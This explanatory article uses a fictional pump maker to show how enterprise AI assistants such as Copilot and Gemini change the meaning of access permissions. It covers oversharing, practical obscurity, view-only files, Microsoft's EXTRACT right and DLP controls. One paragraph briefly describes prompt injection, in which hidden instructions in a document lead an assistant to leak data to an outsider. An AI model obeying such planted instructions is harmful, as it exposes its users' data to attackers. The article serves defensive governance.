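# How AI assistants change the meaning of existing access permissions

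## How permissions work and how an assistant uses them

An access permission is a rule that sets what a person or program may do with particular information. Companies, hospitals and governments keep enormous numbers of them, mostly as settings on files and folders. AI assistants built on language models (programs that produce text in response to text) now search an organisation's files for employees and write answers from what they find. Their makers generally design them to obey existing permissions. But those permissions may no longer protect what they used to, because the people who set them had human readers in mind.

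Halden Pumps, a fictional firm, makes industrial pumps at two factories and employs about 900 people. An analyst in its finance department is preparing next year's budget for the smaller factory. The company secretary, who looks after the board's papers, has given her view-only access to a board paper on whether to sell that factory, so she may not copy, print or forward it. The human resources (HR) department has sent her an investigation report on a bullying complaint there, because any settlement will come out of the factory's budget. HR blacked out the names of the complainant and the witnesses. She can see summaries of a pay survey, which give average pay by department and grade but nobody's salary. She can also open a folder from a 2019 warehouse project, because the project's manager put the whole company on its access list and nobody has looked at the setting since. Nobody broke a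 rule in giving her any of this access.

### The controls on a file

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines *access control* as granting or denying specific requests to obtain and use information. A system uses several mechanisms to decide whether to permit or refuse a request.

An administrator can find out who may open a file by looking at its access control list. NIST's *access control list* entry describes this as a list of the people, groups or programs that may use a resource and what each may do. The list on Halden's 2019 folder has one line, which gives everyone in the company permission to read. NIST's *access type* entry gives the usual terms for these permissions: read, write, execute, append, modify, delete and create. It doesn't include summarising a file or comparing it with another. There was little reason to add these,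 because anyone who could read a file could do both in their head, and no setting would have stopped them.

Listing 900 people separately on every file would be unmanageable, so administrators usually attach permissions to a role, such as "finance analyst", and then put people into the role. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the idea in 1992, and NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC* page credits its success to lower administration costs. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), a study of how well language models reason about such rules, calls traditional access rules explicit and deterministic, meaning that the system determines exactly what each user may reach. Roles are somewhat coarse, because Halden's role covers every finance analyst, whatever each of them is working on this month.

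A sensitivity label records how sensitive a file's content is and, sometimes, how it should be handled. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* compares it to a stamp. Office software stores the label in the file's metadata (data describing the file), so the label stays with the file wherever someone saves it. Depending on the organisation's settings, a label can encrypt the file, add a watermark or footer, or just show its name. An employee who sees "Confidential" at the top of a document therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether any technical restriction applies. Halden's HR department put that label on the investigation report, and at Halden it adds a footer.

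Encryption adds a finer kind of permission, the usage right, which governs what someone may do with a protected file after opening it. Microsoft's *Configure usage rights for Azure Information Protection* lists rights to view, edit, save, print, copy, forward, reply and run macros, among others. A person who may only view an Excel sheet, for example, cannot sort its rows, because sorting requires the right to edit. Microsoft also warns that applications implement the rights differently and advises customers to test them. A usage right is thus partly an instruction to the software that opens the file, and its effect depends on whether the software's developers understood "copy" or "print" the way the file's owner did.

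Data loss prevention (DLP) rules govern whether particular content may be sent to a particular place or put into a particular program. Microsoft explains that each rule pairs conditions with actions. For example, if an email to an outside address contains 95 social security numbers, the rule might warn the sender, block the email unless the sender gives a reason to override the block, or block it with no override. The software identifies the content by matching keywords and text patterns, checking the nearby text, and in some cases applying machine learning.

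Administrators can now write DLP rules for assistants too. In Microsoft's worked example, a company excludes every file labelled "Highly Confidential" from the answers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. Copilot then doesn't use the contents of these files, but it can still cite them, and a reader could learn something from a title like "Closure costs, smaller factory" alone. Such a rule also doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and DLP doesn't scan the contents of files that users upload with their questions.

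### From question to answer

Suppose Halden uses Copilot, and the analyst types an ordinary request, asking what she should know about the smaller factory before she sets its budget.

Microsoft's systems verify her identity before Copilot searches for anything. She signs in with her work account and, if Halden requires multifactor authentication, gives another proof of identity. Halden can add other conditions, such as requiring her laptop to comply with its security settings. Microsoft states that Copilot's access to data is then always limited to the permissions of the signed-in user.

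The next step is retrieval, in which the assistant searches the organisation's files and adds the matching passages to the model's input. Copilot searches an index that Microsoft has already built from the text files in SharePoint, the service where Halden keeps its shared documents. The search matches both keywords and meaning. To match meaning, software turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. In Microsoft's example, a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed". At Halden, a question about the smaller factory could bring up a 2019 note about "the northern site" that never uses the word "factory", which the analyst might well have missed when searching by keyword.

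Since this index covers the whole organisation, the system has to hold back whatever the analyst is not allowed to see. Copilot shows her a result only if she already has access to the file, and indexing alone does not change anyone's permissions. Companies that build their own assistants have to build this filter themselves. Microsoft (2026) describes one method, which copies each document's permissions into the search index when the document is added, then checks them against the user's identity when the user makes a query. The copied permissions can become outdated. Microsoft says of its Azure search service that users need not worry about off-limits material "as long as the permissions metadata is refreshed". If Halden ran such a system, took the analyst off an access list on Monday and refreshed the index on Wednesday, she would keep her old access through the assistant for two days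 after her removal.

The filter mostly works on whole documents. *Permit*, a paper on controlling what models generate for different users, describes the common practice as filtering retrieved documents or redacting sensitive fields in the final output (*Permit*, 2026). The redacted report, the pay summaries and the 2019 folder all pass because the analyst is allowed to open them. Whether the board paper passes depends on how the company secretary made it view-only. According to Microsoft, permission to view is enough for an ordinary file, but if he encrypted it, the analyst also needs the right to copy its text before Copilot can use it.

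Copilot then adds the passages to the analyst's question and sends everything to the language model, a step Microsoft calls grounding. The model does not check any access control list at this point. It works from text that has already passed the filter, in which a paragraph of the investigation report may appear next to a pay table and a seven-year-old meeting note. The files had separate permissions, but those permissions don't govern what happens when their contents are combined. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that individually authorised accesses can together produce unauthorised knowledge.

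The answer comes back with citations and the highest-ranking sensitivity label among its sources. If the analyst asks Copilot in Word to draft a budget note from the investigation report, the new document inherits the report's label and any protection that comes with it, although she can replace the label afterwards. The summary, answer or draft is derived text, meaning that no one at Halden wrote it or set a permission with it in mind.

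Finally, the system writes a log entry, which according to Microsoft identifies the user, the time, the application, the files that Copilot used, their labels, and any policy that blocked it. The Office 365 for IT Pros article *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* reported that some entries had lacked data about files until someone alerted Microsoft, which fixed the fault. Even a complete entry would show an auditor at Halden only that Copilot read the investigation report and the pay summaries for the analyst. To find out what she learned from them, the auditor would have to read Copilot's answer, which Microsoft stores in her mailbox.

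### What the rule states and what its author assumed

Every check in that sequence can work perfectly, and Microsoft assures users that "Your permissions are always enforced." With a free month, the analyst could have done the assistant's work herself by opening every file on every list that includes her, taking notes and comparing them. But Halden's managers never had to plan for that. They set permissions for someone who reads slowly, copies by hand, remembers little of what she read last year and asks few questions, and some of the protection came from those habits, not from any setting.

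| What the analyst can open | What the permission states | What its author assumed |
|---|---|---|
| View-only board paper | She may read it, but not copy, print or forward it | She will carry away only what she remembers or retypes |
| Redacted investigation report | She may read everything except the names | She will not check the remaining details against rotas, emails and calendars |
| Summaries of the pay survey | She may see averages, but no individual salaries | She will glance at a few tables and not work backwards from them |
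| 2019 project folder | Everyone in the company may read it | Hardly anyone will come across it |

Legal scholars noticed this sort of dependence before language models existed. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) disputed the view that law is the main protection for privacy and drew attention to physical and technological barriers that also protect it. Some barriers are explicit, meaning that somebody put them up to keep others out. Others, which he called latent, protect people only because an intrusion happens to be slow or expensive. A latent barrier can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. At Halden, the tedium of going through old folders was a latent barrier, and the firm lost it when it bought an assistant, probably without discussing it.

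In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei (2026) argues that sixty years of access-control design relied on a related assumption, that trusted program code fixes the set of possible requests in advance, whereas AI agents choose what to request. Wei writes mainly about agents that act with some independence, and Halden's assistant is less independent. Still, when the analyst asked about a budget, the search brought in the 2019 folder, which she had not asked for.

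Microsoft lets administrators flag a SharePoint site so that Copilot and company-wide search skip it. According to Microsoft, people with access can still visit the site and open its files. The setting makes sense only if being able to open a file is different from being likely to find it, and an access control list covers only whether someone can open it.

The owner of a file therefore wants more from a permission than it states. A useful term for this wider meaning is policy semantics, the set of acts and outcomes that a permission is meant to allow or forbid. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, makes the related argument that restrictions must keep their meaning as they pass from one system to another. Access control lists and usage rights name acts, such as reading or printing, which software can check when they happen. But when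 HR blacked out the names in the investigation report, it wanted to prevent an outcome. Readers were not supposed to learn who complained, yet the analyst could learn this without performing any forbidden act.

Some permissions still serve their purpose when the assumptions behind them fail, and others do not. An access list that keeps the analyst out of the chief executive's mailbox never depended on her being slow. It works as well with an assistant as without one, because the filter removes those emails before the model receives anything.

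Security researchers give more attention to a different danger, prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document so that an assistant processing the text leaks data to the outsider. Microsoft's audit log has a separate field for it. The defence is to detect or block the attack. At Halden there may be no attacker. The analyst asks a reasonable question about a budget, the assistant checks her permissions correctly, and both may be following every rule the firm has written.

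## Files that staff could open but never found

When Halden's analyst asked about the smaller factory's budget, the assistant's answer drew on a 2019 project folder that she hadn't known existed. Suppliers of assistants argue that the assistant adds no exposure in such cases, because it shows people only what they may already open, and showing them that discloses nothing new. On this view, if the analyst read something she shouldn't have, whoever set the folder's permissions is at fault.

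The premise about access is mostly true, except when software has faults or copies of permissions are out of date. Even in the fault of early 2026, when Copilot summarised confidential emails despite a DLP rule, the messages were in users' own folders, as John (2026) notes in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*.

The premise about disclosure is weaker, because it equates permission to open a file with knowledge of its contents. A security team could estimate the analyst's exposure by multiplying, for each file she can open, the chance that she reads it by the harm if she does, then adding up the results. Her permissions determine which files are counted, and an assistant adds none, but it can raise the chance that she reads an old, forgotten file from almost nothing to roughly the chance that she asks a related question. The defence is correct if exposure means the list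 of files she could open, but its conclusion doesn't follow if exposure means what she is likely to find out.

### How oversharing builds up

Oversharing means granting access to more people than the owner of the information intended or the work requires. It usually builds up through many small decisions. Someone at Halden wants six colleagues to see a spreadsheet before lunch, so he picks a link that works for anyone in the company. Listing six names would take longer, and one of those colleagues might write back to say that the file won't open. According to Microsoft, SharePoint's sharing settings default to the most permissive option until an administrator changes them. SharePoint also has a built-in group called "Everyone except external users", which lets a site owner give the entire staff access at once.

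Groups and folders spread access further. A folder normally inherits the permissions of the site it sits in, and a member of a group gets whatever access the group has. Suppose Halden's HR department stores disciplinary letters on a site that the "Managers" group can read. Two years later, someone in IT adds every team leader to that group so that they can see a training calendar. The team leaders can now open the letters, although nobody has changed the letters' permissions.

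Staff may also keep access that nobody removes, such as permissions left over from a finished project. Schafer (2026), in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, observes that permissions often outlast the business decisions behind them, and that an organisation can lose track of who sees what without any incident to draw attention to it. His firm, DAC Systems, sells assessments of this kind of problem, but the observation is plausible. Employees quickly report missing access, but they usually don't notice when they have too much and would have little reason to report it if they did.

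### What effort used to prevent

Suppose the analyst can open 50,000 files and wants to know whether any of them contain something interesting. An indexed search takes seconds, but spending 30 seconds on each file would take her about 417 hours. That is more than ten weeks of full-time work, or over three years at half an hour per working day.

The change Copilot brings is partly one of degree, since SharePoint had keyword search long before Copilot and any employee could search it for "redundancy". Microsoft's earlier tool Delve, which showed people documents their colleagues were working on, caused similar alarm. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) attributes that alarm to careless permissions and adds that Copilot is better than Delve at finding documents.

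An employee using keyword search has to suspect that a file exists, think of the right search term and decide to go looking. Most people know when they are prying, and many stop for that reason. Halden's analyst never decided to go looking, because the assistant did the searching for her.

In December 2026, Kyler Cheatham, who co-founded a technology advisory firm, posted a comedy sketch about the same problem on TikTok. In it, a fictional employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot's answer draws on a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share", and Brenda learns that her job ends in February. John, who wrote about the video for *Fortune*, used it to introduce security researchers who consider the risk real. One of them, Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told John that his firm had seen many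 cases in which AI agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had access to it. He said the designers of enterprise permission systems assumed that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans", but agents don't get tired or frustrated.

Zenity sells software for policing agents, and Bargury gave no names or numbers to support the "many cases". His point about friction doesn't depend on them, though, and Microsoft's documentation supports it. *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes an invented company, Contoso Electronics, with a budgeting site that contains important business information. The owner hasn't set proper permissions because most people there don't know the site exists. When Alex, a marketing specialist, asks Copilot about budgets, the answer comes from that site. The owner was relying on people not knowing about the site, and Copilot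 showed Alex its information without granting any new permissions.

### Practical obscurity

American lawyers have argued about a version of the second premise since 1989, when the Supreme Court decided *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A CBS journalist and a press-freedom group had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for Charles Medico's "rap sheet", a summary of his arrests, charges and convictions. State investigators had linked his family's company to organised crime. The requesters argued that Medico had little privacy left to lose, because the events on a rap sheet were largely in public records already, at courthouses and police stations.

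The Court ruled against them. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that there was a "vast difference" between records that someone might find after a diligent search of files around the country and a computerised summary held in one place. A person could have a real interest in what he called "practical obscurity", meaning that information stays hard to find even though anyone is entitled to look for it.

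This comes close to rejecting the vendors' second premise, but the Court was interpreting an exemption for law-enforcement records in a statute about what the government must release, not setting a rule for office software. A rap sheet is also a compilation, which raises the separate problem of combining records. A company that wants to keep its restructuring plan quiet cannot claim the privacy interest of a man with a criminal record, though the comparison fits its employees better, since their salaries and complaints are in the same folders.

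Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the decision's result but objected to a flat rule against releasing rap sheets. He asked what would happen if one showed that a candidate for Congress had a recent conviction for tax fraud. The Court had held that the Act's central purpose was to let citizens see what their government was doing. When Congress amended the Act in 1996, it included a finding that the Act gave people access for "any public or private purpose", which is hard to reconcile with the Court's narrower reading. Supporters of open records object more generally that when public information is hard to find, access depends on money and patience. A newspaper or a private investigator can pay someone to visit the courthouses, while a tenant checking on a landlord probably can't.

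Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman argued in *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013) that the idea deserved more use, and that courts and lawmakers had largely ignored obscurity on the internet because nobody had clearly defined it. They proposed that information online is obscure when it lacks at least one of four things: visibility to search, unprotected access, identification of the people involved, and clarity to the reader. Their test works well for Halden's 2019 folder. Access was already unprotected, and the files named people in plain English. The folder lacked only visibility to a search that someone would actually make, which the assistant supplied.

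Records can also become easier to find while the legal right of access stays the same. In 1996 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that people facing trial had no privacy interest in their police booking photographs. Twenty years later, in *Detroit Free Press v. Department of Justice*, the full court overruled that decision, partly because the internet had made such photographs permanent and easy to find.

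### Cases and surveys

Published accounts of an assistant exposing files at a named organisation are rare. Some of the best public evidence comes from the Australian government, which tried Copilot across many of its agencies in 2024. *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*, part of the Digital Transformation Agency's official evaluation, reports that Copilot let some participants reach documents they should not have had permission to access. Participants described sensitive data coming up because staff had not classified or stored it properly. The evaluation does not count these cases or name the agencies. One agency's representative blamed poor information management in SharePoint for staff finding things they shouldn't have been able to open, and called this a governance issue and "not a Copilot issue". The representative was probably right about the cause, but the staff still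 found the information after they got Copilot.

Few cases become public. Nobody breaks in, so a company may not consider the event a breach. The person who knows most about it is the employee who read something sensitive, such as her manager's salary, and she may prefer to keep quiet.

Two surveys from 2026 give some idea of how common these conditions are. Censuswide polled 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees between May and July. The poll was for Syskit, a firm that sells software for governing Microsoft 365. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 76% said their organisation had deployed or piloted an enterprise AI tool, such as Copilot, on its Microsoft 365 data. Only 43% said it had first completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing risk. Published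 accounts of the survey leave some doubt about whether the 43% is a share of all respondents or only of those with a tool. If it is a share of all respondents, as many as 57% of the organisations with a tool could have done the review, which would make the result much less alarming.

Poireault reports that 41% of respondents had SharePoint sites open to all staff without restriction, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". Almost half named teams, groups and sites without an owner as a key concern. Although 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, only 4% could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour.

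In Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026), 91% of respondents were confident that AI would show users only content they were authorised to see, and 58% admitted that departments which should not see confidential content could currently reach it. These answers are compatible, because an assistant can obey permissions that are themselves wrong, though Syskit treats them as a gap between confidence and reality.

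CoreView, which sells administration and security software for Microsoft 365, surveyed 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers, 86% of them in the United States. Its *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that 66% had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment over concerns that AI could expose confidential SharePoint data. The announcement omits the wording of the question, and the figure combines pauses of a few weeks with cancellations. It doesn't contradict Syskit's 76%, since a company can delay a deployment and complete it later. Sources differ on what another result, 73%, measures. CoreView reports that 73% are concerned that AI is already exposing sensitive information internally, whereas Palmer's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (2026) gives 73% as the share of delaying organisations that named such exposure as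 their reason.

Syskit and CoreView both sell tools for managing permissions, so they had little to gain from finding permissions in good order, and CoreView's announcement advertises a product for cleaning up SharePoint. Their figures are decent evidence that administrators know about oversharing and worry about it. Neither survey measured how often an assistant has shown employees something they shouldn't have read. Syskit found that 90% of respondents had suffered or suspected a security incident in the past two years, but that includes any incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access, with or without AI, and the confirmed share was 39%.

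### Repairing the permissions

Defenders of assistants argue, with good reason, that obscurity was never a security control. Nobody at Halden chose it, tested it or knew how strong it was. It also gave the least protection against the most dangerous people, such as a resentful employee with time to search, or a criminal with a stolen password and software for searching files. On this view, the assistant helps owners by revealing open folders while they can still close them. Simon Azzopardi, CoreView's chief executive, made much the same point in the company's announcement, saying that the risk was always there and AI has made it visible.

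The reply is right about the remedy. Closing the 2019 folder would let Halden stop the analyst, the employee with a grudge and the criminal, and obscurity never stopped all three. The reply is less convincing as a defence of switching the assistant on first. The person who discovers an open folder usually doesn't own it and has no obligation to report it. The assistant can also search every open file from its first day, while the repairs may take months. In CoreView's survey, 63% of organisations put off or limited user access reviews because they took too long, and 46% struggled to get employees to complete them.

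Microsoft describes oversharing as one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot, and publishes a plan for reducing it in three phases (pilot, deploy and operate). In the optional pilot phase, a company gives Copilot to a subset of its users and includes up to 100 popular, low-risk sites.

The detailed work begins with an assessment that flags overshared content and sites that are inactive or have no owner. Microsoft advises administrators to repeat it every 30 days. Administrators can then set policies that automatically email site owners for confirmation that a site is still needed and that its members and permissions are correct. They can also archive inactive sites, which closes them to users until someone reactivates them, and tighten the default sharing settings so that oversharing doesn't recur.

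Several reports help to find the worst sites. One lists the 100 sites where staff shared the most content with the entire organisation in the past 28 days. Halden's folder would not appear in it, because its manager opened the folder to everyone seven years ago. Halden would need the separate baseline report, which covers current permissions, however old they are.

Once administrators have found a risky site, they can use Microsoft's Restricted Access Control to limit it to chosen groups. This shuts out everyone else, including people with an old permission or a working link. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that the restriction would also apply to search results, which suggests that users could previously see results for files they could no longer open.

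None of this can be fully automatic, because software cannot easily tell whether access was given by mistake or on purpose. Schafer points out that a business may have good reasons for giving access across departments, and that removing it without asking can interrupt legitimate work. For example, Halden's maintenance team may still use the 2019 folder for its floor plans, and only someone who knows the warehouse could confirm that.

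### Hiding sites from search

Companies that can't wait for the repairs can instead leave the permissions alone and make the files harder to find, as they were before. Microsoft has offered two ways to do this.

Restricted SharePoint Search, the older of the two, limits company-wide search and Copilot to up to 100 sites that an administrator has approved. Both still include files that users own, have recently opened or have received directly from a colleague, as well as sites they visit often. The setting also restricts searches by staff who don't use Copilot. Office 365 for IT Pros called it "horrible but expedient".

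Restricted SharePoint Search will stop working after 31 January 2027. Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) says that the company won't move customers' settings to the replacement automatically, and that restricted content may become discoverable if customers do nothing. A company that used the feature to hide sites and never fixed their permissions could therefore find that those sites are discoverable again. Berry's *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* (2026) adds that the replacement may require extra licences.

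With that replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, an administrator instead picks individual risky sites to hide. Until July 2026, a file on a hidden site could still appear for someone who had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Microsoft (2026) then announced that it was closing this gap and removing the Copilot buttons from hidden sites. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) rates the setting among the most important controls for a Copilot deployment.

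If Halden hid the site containing the 2019 folder, the analyst's budget question would no longer bring up the folder. She could still open it from an old link, and so could anyone who had taken over her account. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, searches started within a hidden site still work, and so does asking Copilot in Word to summarise an open document. The setting doesn't cover OneDrive, where employees keep their own work files and often share them. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the setting can take over a week to work fully. Microsoft also cautions against hiding too much, since Copilot gives worse answers when it has less to draw on.

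Restricted Content Discovery therefore recreates practical obscurity, but this time an administrator has chosen it and can see where it applies. It helps prevent accidental discovery, which is what happened to the analyst, but does little to stop someone determined. Microsoft presents it as a way to gain time to review permissions. Halden could hide the site immediately, ask the former project manager who still needs the folder, cut the access list to those people and make the site searchable again. The board paper would need a different solution, because the company secretary meant the analyst to read it.

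## View-only files

The view-only permission on Halden's board paper prevents editing, copying, printing and forwarding. The ban on editing keeps the text the same for every director. The other bans keep it in one place, so the company secretary knows who has it.

An organisation can want people to read a file without being able to copy it. Google (2020) let administrators write data loss prevention (DLP) rules that stop people who can only view or comment on a file in Drive, its storage service, from downloading, printing or copying it. One reason it gave was that only a single version of a sensitive document would exist. According to Google's *Drive IRM Update* (2025), file owners can now impose the same restriction on editors. A restricted editor can rewrite the whole document but paste its text only within that document.

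An assistant that only answers questions does not break a view-only file's ban on editing. It may break the ban on copying, because it is not obvious whether restating a file's contents counts as viewing or copying.

### Viewing or copying

Arguably, the assistant is only helping the analyst read. Software copies text whenever it displays a file. The server sends the board paper to her laptop, which holds it in memory, and for a blind employee a screen reader turns it into speech. Nobody counts these as breaches of a view-only permission, because the text reaches only someone who may read it. Copilot also gives its answer only to her. If the company secretary would let a colleague with the same access explain the pension figures to her, he seems to have little reason to object when a program explains them.

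The argument for calling it copying is that the answer gives her text in a chat window, outside the protected file, which she can paste into an email. That text may contain the asking price, the closing date and the number of redundancies, which is most of what the company secretary wanted to keep in the file. If the ban on copying let her take the content in other words, it would protect little except the wording.

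The first argument is about the model reading the file, and the second is about what it writes. A summary would be close to viewing if it stayed in the same window as the file, under the same restrictions. Copilot's answers usually don't stay there, although a label passed on to a generated document can restore some of the restrictions. For an owner who wants to keep the text in one place, copying seems a better description than viewing.

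### VIEW and EXTRACT

Microsoft also treats summarising a file as copying, but only for encrypted content. The VIEW usage right lets someone open and read a file, and the EXTRACT right, which Office programs display as "Copy", lets them copy text out of it. If the analyst has both rights to the board paper, Copilot can summarise it for her. If she has only VIEW, Microsoft says that Copilot won't summarise the paper but can give her a link to it. If she opens it in Word, she can't use Copilot there at all.

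EXTRACT is much older than Copilot. Microsoft traces these usage rights back to Windows Server Rights Management, and many office workers have seen them in "Do Not Forward" emails, which the recipient can't forward, print or copy text from. Tying Copilot to an old right had the advantage that nobody had to relabel existing files. If someone at Halden had encrypted a file years earlier and withheld the right to copy, Copilot could not summarise it for its readers from the day Halden bought the assistant.

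The disadvantage is that an owner can't use the EXTRACT right alone to let people copy from a file but stop Copilot from summarising it. Suppose the company secretary wants the analyst to paste one table from the board paper into her budget. He has to grant her EXTRACT, and Copilot can then summarise the whole paper for her. A separate right for machine processing would avoid this.

EXTRACT is easy to grant by accident. When an administrator sets up a label that encrypts files, Microsoft's portal defaults to the Editor permission level, which includes EXTRACT. Outlook's "Encrypt-Only" option also includes EXTRACT, though its name sounds about as strict as "Do Not Forward".

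People can also withhold the EXTRACT right by accident. Karin Skapski, a consultant writing for Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, points out that employees who choose permissions themselves may not know about the right or may forget it. They are unlikely to notice the mistake, because whoever encrypts a file automatically gets every right to it, so Copilot works normally for them but fails for their colleagues. A reader can check by setting Word for Windows to show permissions in its status bar and looking for a "Yes" or "No" beside "Copy".

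When a file's permissions are chosen in this way, Copilot generally can't read the file while it is closed, even if the analyst has EXTRACT, unless she types a slash in her request and chooses the file. Copilot can use the file once she has it open.

Microsoft has kept the basic rule, which requires both VIEW and EXTRACT rights, as it has added products. In June 2026 it documented the rule for Copilot Cowork, a version of the assistant that carries out longer tasks across several programs.

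### Gaps in the rule

Even so, Copilot can sometimes read a file whose owner has tried to prevent copying. Microsoft still documented three such cases in April 2026.

In one exception, the encryption doesn't come from the label. Suppose the company secretary labels the board paper "General", which at Halden doesn't encrypt anything, and then uses Word's own restriction command to encrypt it and forbid copying. Copilot Chat can return the paper's content to the analyst although she has only VIEW. Elsewhere in the same documentation, Microsoft states that Copilot honours EXTRACT "however it was applied to the content", which is hard to reconcile with this exception. The Cowork documentation doesn't settle the matter, because Microsoft writes there that AI apps "can still check" for both rights when a file has encryption but no label, but doesn't quite promise that they do. A company with many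 such files should test Copilot on a harmless one, and would be safer applying encryption through labels.

SharePoint libraries, which are shared collections of files, have another gap. An administrator can set a library to restrict copying, but SharePoint applies the restriction only to the copies people download. Copilot reads the original in the library, which the restriction doesn't cover. This design made sense when employees had to download a file to do much with it. Microsoft advises customers who want to stop Copilot from reading the files to use a label that encrypts them and withholds the EXTRACT right.

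The remaining gap is in Microsoft's browser, Edge. If the analyst opens the encrypted board paper in Word for the web, the browser has to show her readable text. Copilot in Edge can use the page in the active tab, so it can work with the paper even though she lacks the EXTRACT right. Companies can prevent this with DLP rules in Edge. According to Practical 365, a rule on employees' devices that blocks copying sensitive content to the clipboard also prevents it.

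Edge also has a broader setting that controls whether Copilot can read web pages. If the administrator doesn't configure it, Microsoft allows access by default outside the European Union and blocks it inside, and users can change this. Two employees of the same company, one in Ohio and one in Lyon, might therefore get different results from the same encrypted file. Microsoft (2025) described a newer feature, in a notice first published in November 2025 and updated in October 2026, that lets Copilot in Edge answer questions about several open tabs at once. The feature is off by default, and Copilot can't use it on pages that a DLP rule or the page-access setting blocks it from reading.

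In all these cases, the text reaches Copilot without any software checking for the EXTRACT right. An administrator who has withheld that right therefore still has to consider where else a reader could display or store the file.

### Other ways to keep Copilot out

Halden could replace or supplement EXTRACT with other controls, such as the DLP rule for Copilot, which works whether or not a file's label encrypts it. Until spring 2026, such a rule missed files on a laptop or USB stick when someone opened them in Office. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains that the online service behind some Office features looked up a file's label through its SharePoint or OneDrive address, which these files don't have. Microsoft changed Word, Excel and PowerPoint to pass the label on directly, and planned to finish the rollout in May.

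Double Key Encryption is a much stronger measure. It uses two keys, one of which the customer keeps, so Microsoft can't decrypt a stored file by itself. Copilot doesn't return such a file in its answers, and the user can't use Copilot in a program that has the file open. According to Practical 365, no Microsoft 365 service can read these files in storage, which presumably rules out searching their text.

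Administrators can also add a setting called BlockContentAnalysisServices to a label. Microsoft introduced it in 2024 to stop Office programs from sending a file's content to certain online services, including Copilot. Microsoft has since extended the block to every such service for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, according to its *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* (2026). The setting is hard to find because, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026), it doesn't appear in Microsoft's administration portal, and administrators can see or change it only with PowerShell commands. Practical 365's *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services* found that the setting affects only files labelled after an administrator adds it, so older files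 aren't covered until someone labels them again.

Sources disagree about how far this block extends. Office 365 for IT Pros says people can still find the files through search but Copilot can't extract their content. However, CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes Microsoft documentation saying that content excluded from Copilot in Office programs "remains available" to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. Microsoft's 2026 extension concerned Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so it may not have blocked access in Teams and Copilot Chat. An administrator who wants to keep Copilot Chat from using these files should probably add a DLP rule.

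| Control | What it blocks | What remains possible | What staff lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label without EXTRACT | Copilot summaries for anyone who has only VIEW | Links to the file, summaries for whoever encrypted it, and the gaps described above | The ability to copy any text themselves |
| DLP rule for Copilot | Copilot's use of items with a chosen label, even for their author | Citations of the file, and analysis of a copy that a user uploads with a question | Copilot's help with those items, though they can still copy text by hand |
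| Double Key Encryption | Copilot, and any other Microsoft 365 service that would read the stored file | Reading by people with access to both keys | Copilot and many other online features |
| BlockContentAnalysisServices | Copilot and other online analysis in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Finding the file by search, and possibly Copilot Chat | Text predictions, suggested email replies and some DLP checks in the classic version of Outlook |

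The losses in the last row include the DLP checks in classic Outlook, which can warn an employee who is about to send sensitive content to the wrong address. A company that blocks analysis to protect a file from software may therefore give up some protection against human mistakes.

Withholding EXTRACT suits the board paper, because the company secretary objects to copying by anyone. It would suit Halden's price list badly, because the sales team copies prices from it all day. If the managers wanted to keep only Copilot away from the list, a DLP rule would work better. They should expect complaints, though, as Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* rates the effect of such rules on users as "High". Users may at least find the blocks less confusing than before, because in July 2026 Microsoft (2026) introduced a standard message telling them that their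 organisation's policy, not a fault in Copilot, has restricted the content.

### Google's rule for Gemini

Google's rule has the same result as Microsoft's but doesn't require encryption. According to Google's *What controls Gemini's access to Workspace data*, its assistant, Gemini, can't access a file shared with a user if the owner doesn't let that user download, copy and print it. If the owner leaves downloading and copying on, as in much ordinary view-only sharing, Gemini can access the file.

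Administrators can impose the restriction through a DLP rule, either on viewers and commenters only or on everyone, including the owner. Google's *Prevent users from downloading, printing, or copying files* states that Gemini can't access the files on a restricted user's behalf. On that wording, a restricted editor could rewrite a whole document but couldn't get a summary of it from Gemini. The rule doesn't affect a file that someone is already viewing until the file reloads, and it doesn't prevent printing in Preview mode.

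Google's distinction between people and software is especially clear in Gmail, which lets one person give another access to an inbox. Halden's chief executive could have her office manager read and answer her messages, but according to Google, Gemini can't use those messages when he asks it a question. It can use only the messages in his own inbox.

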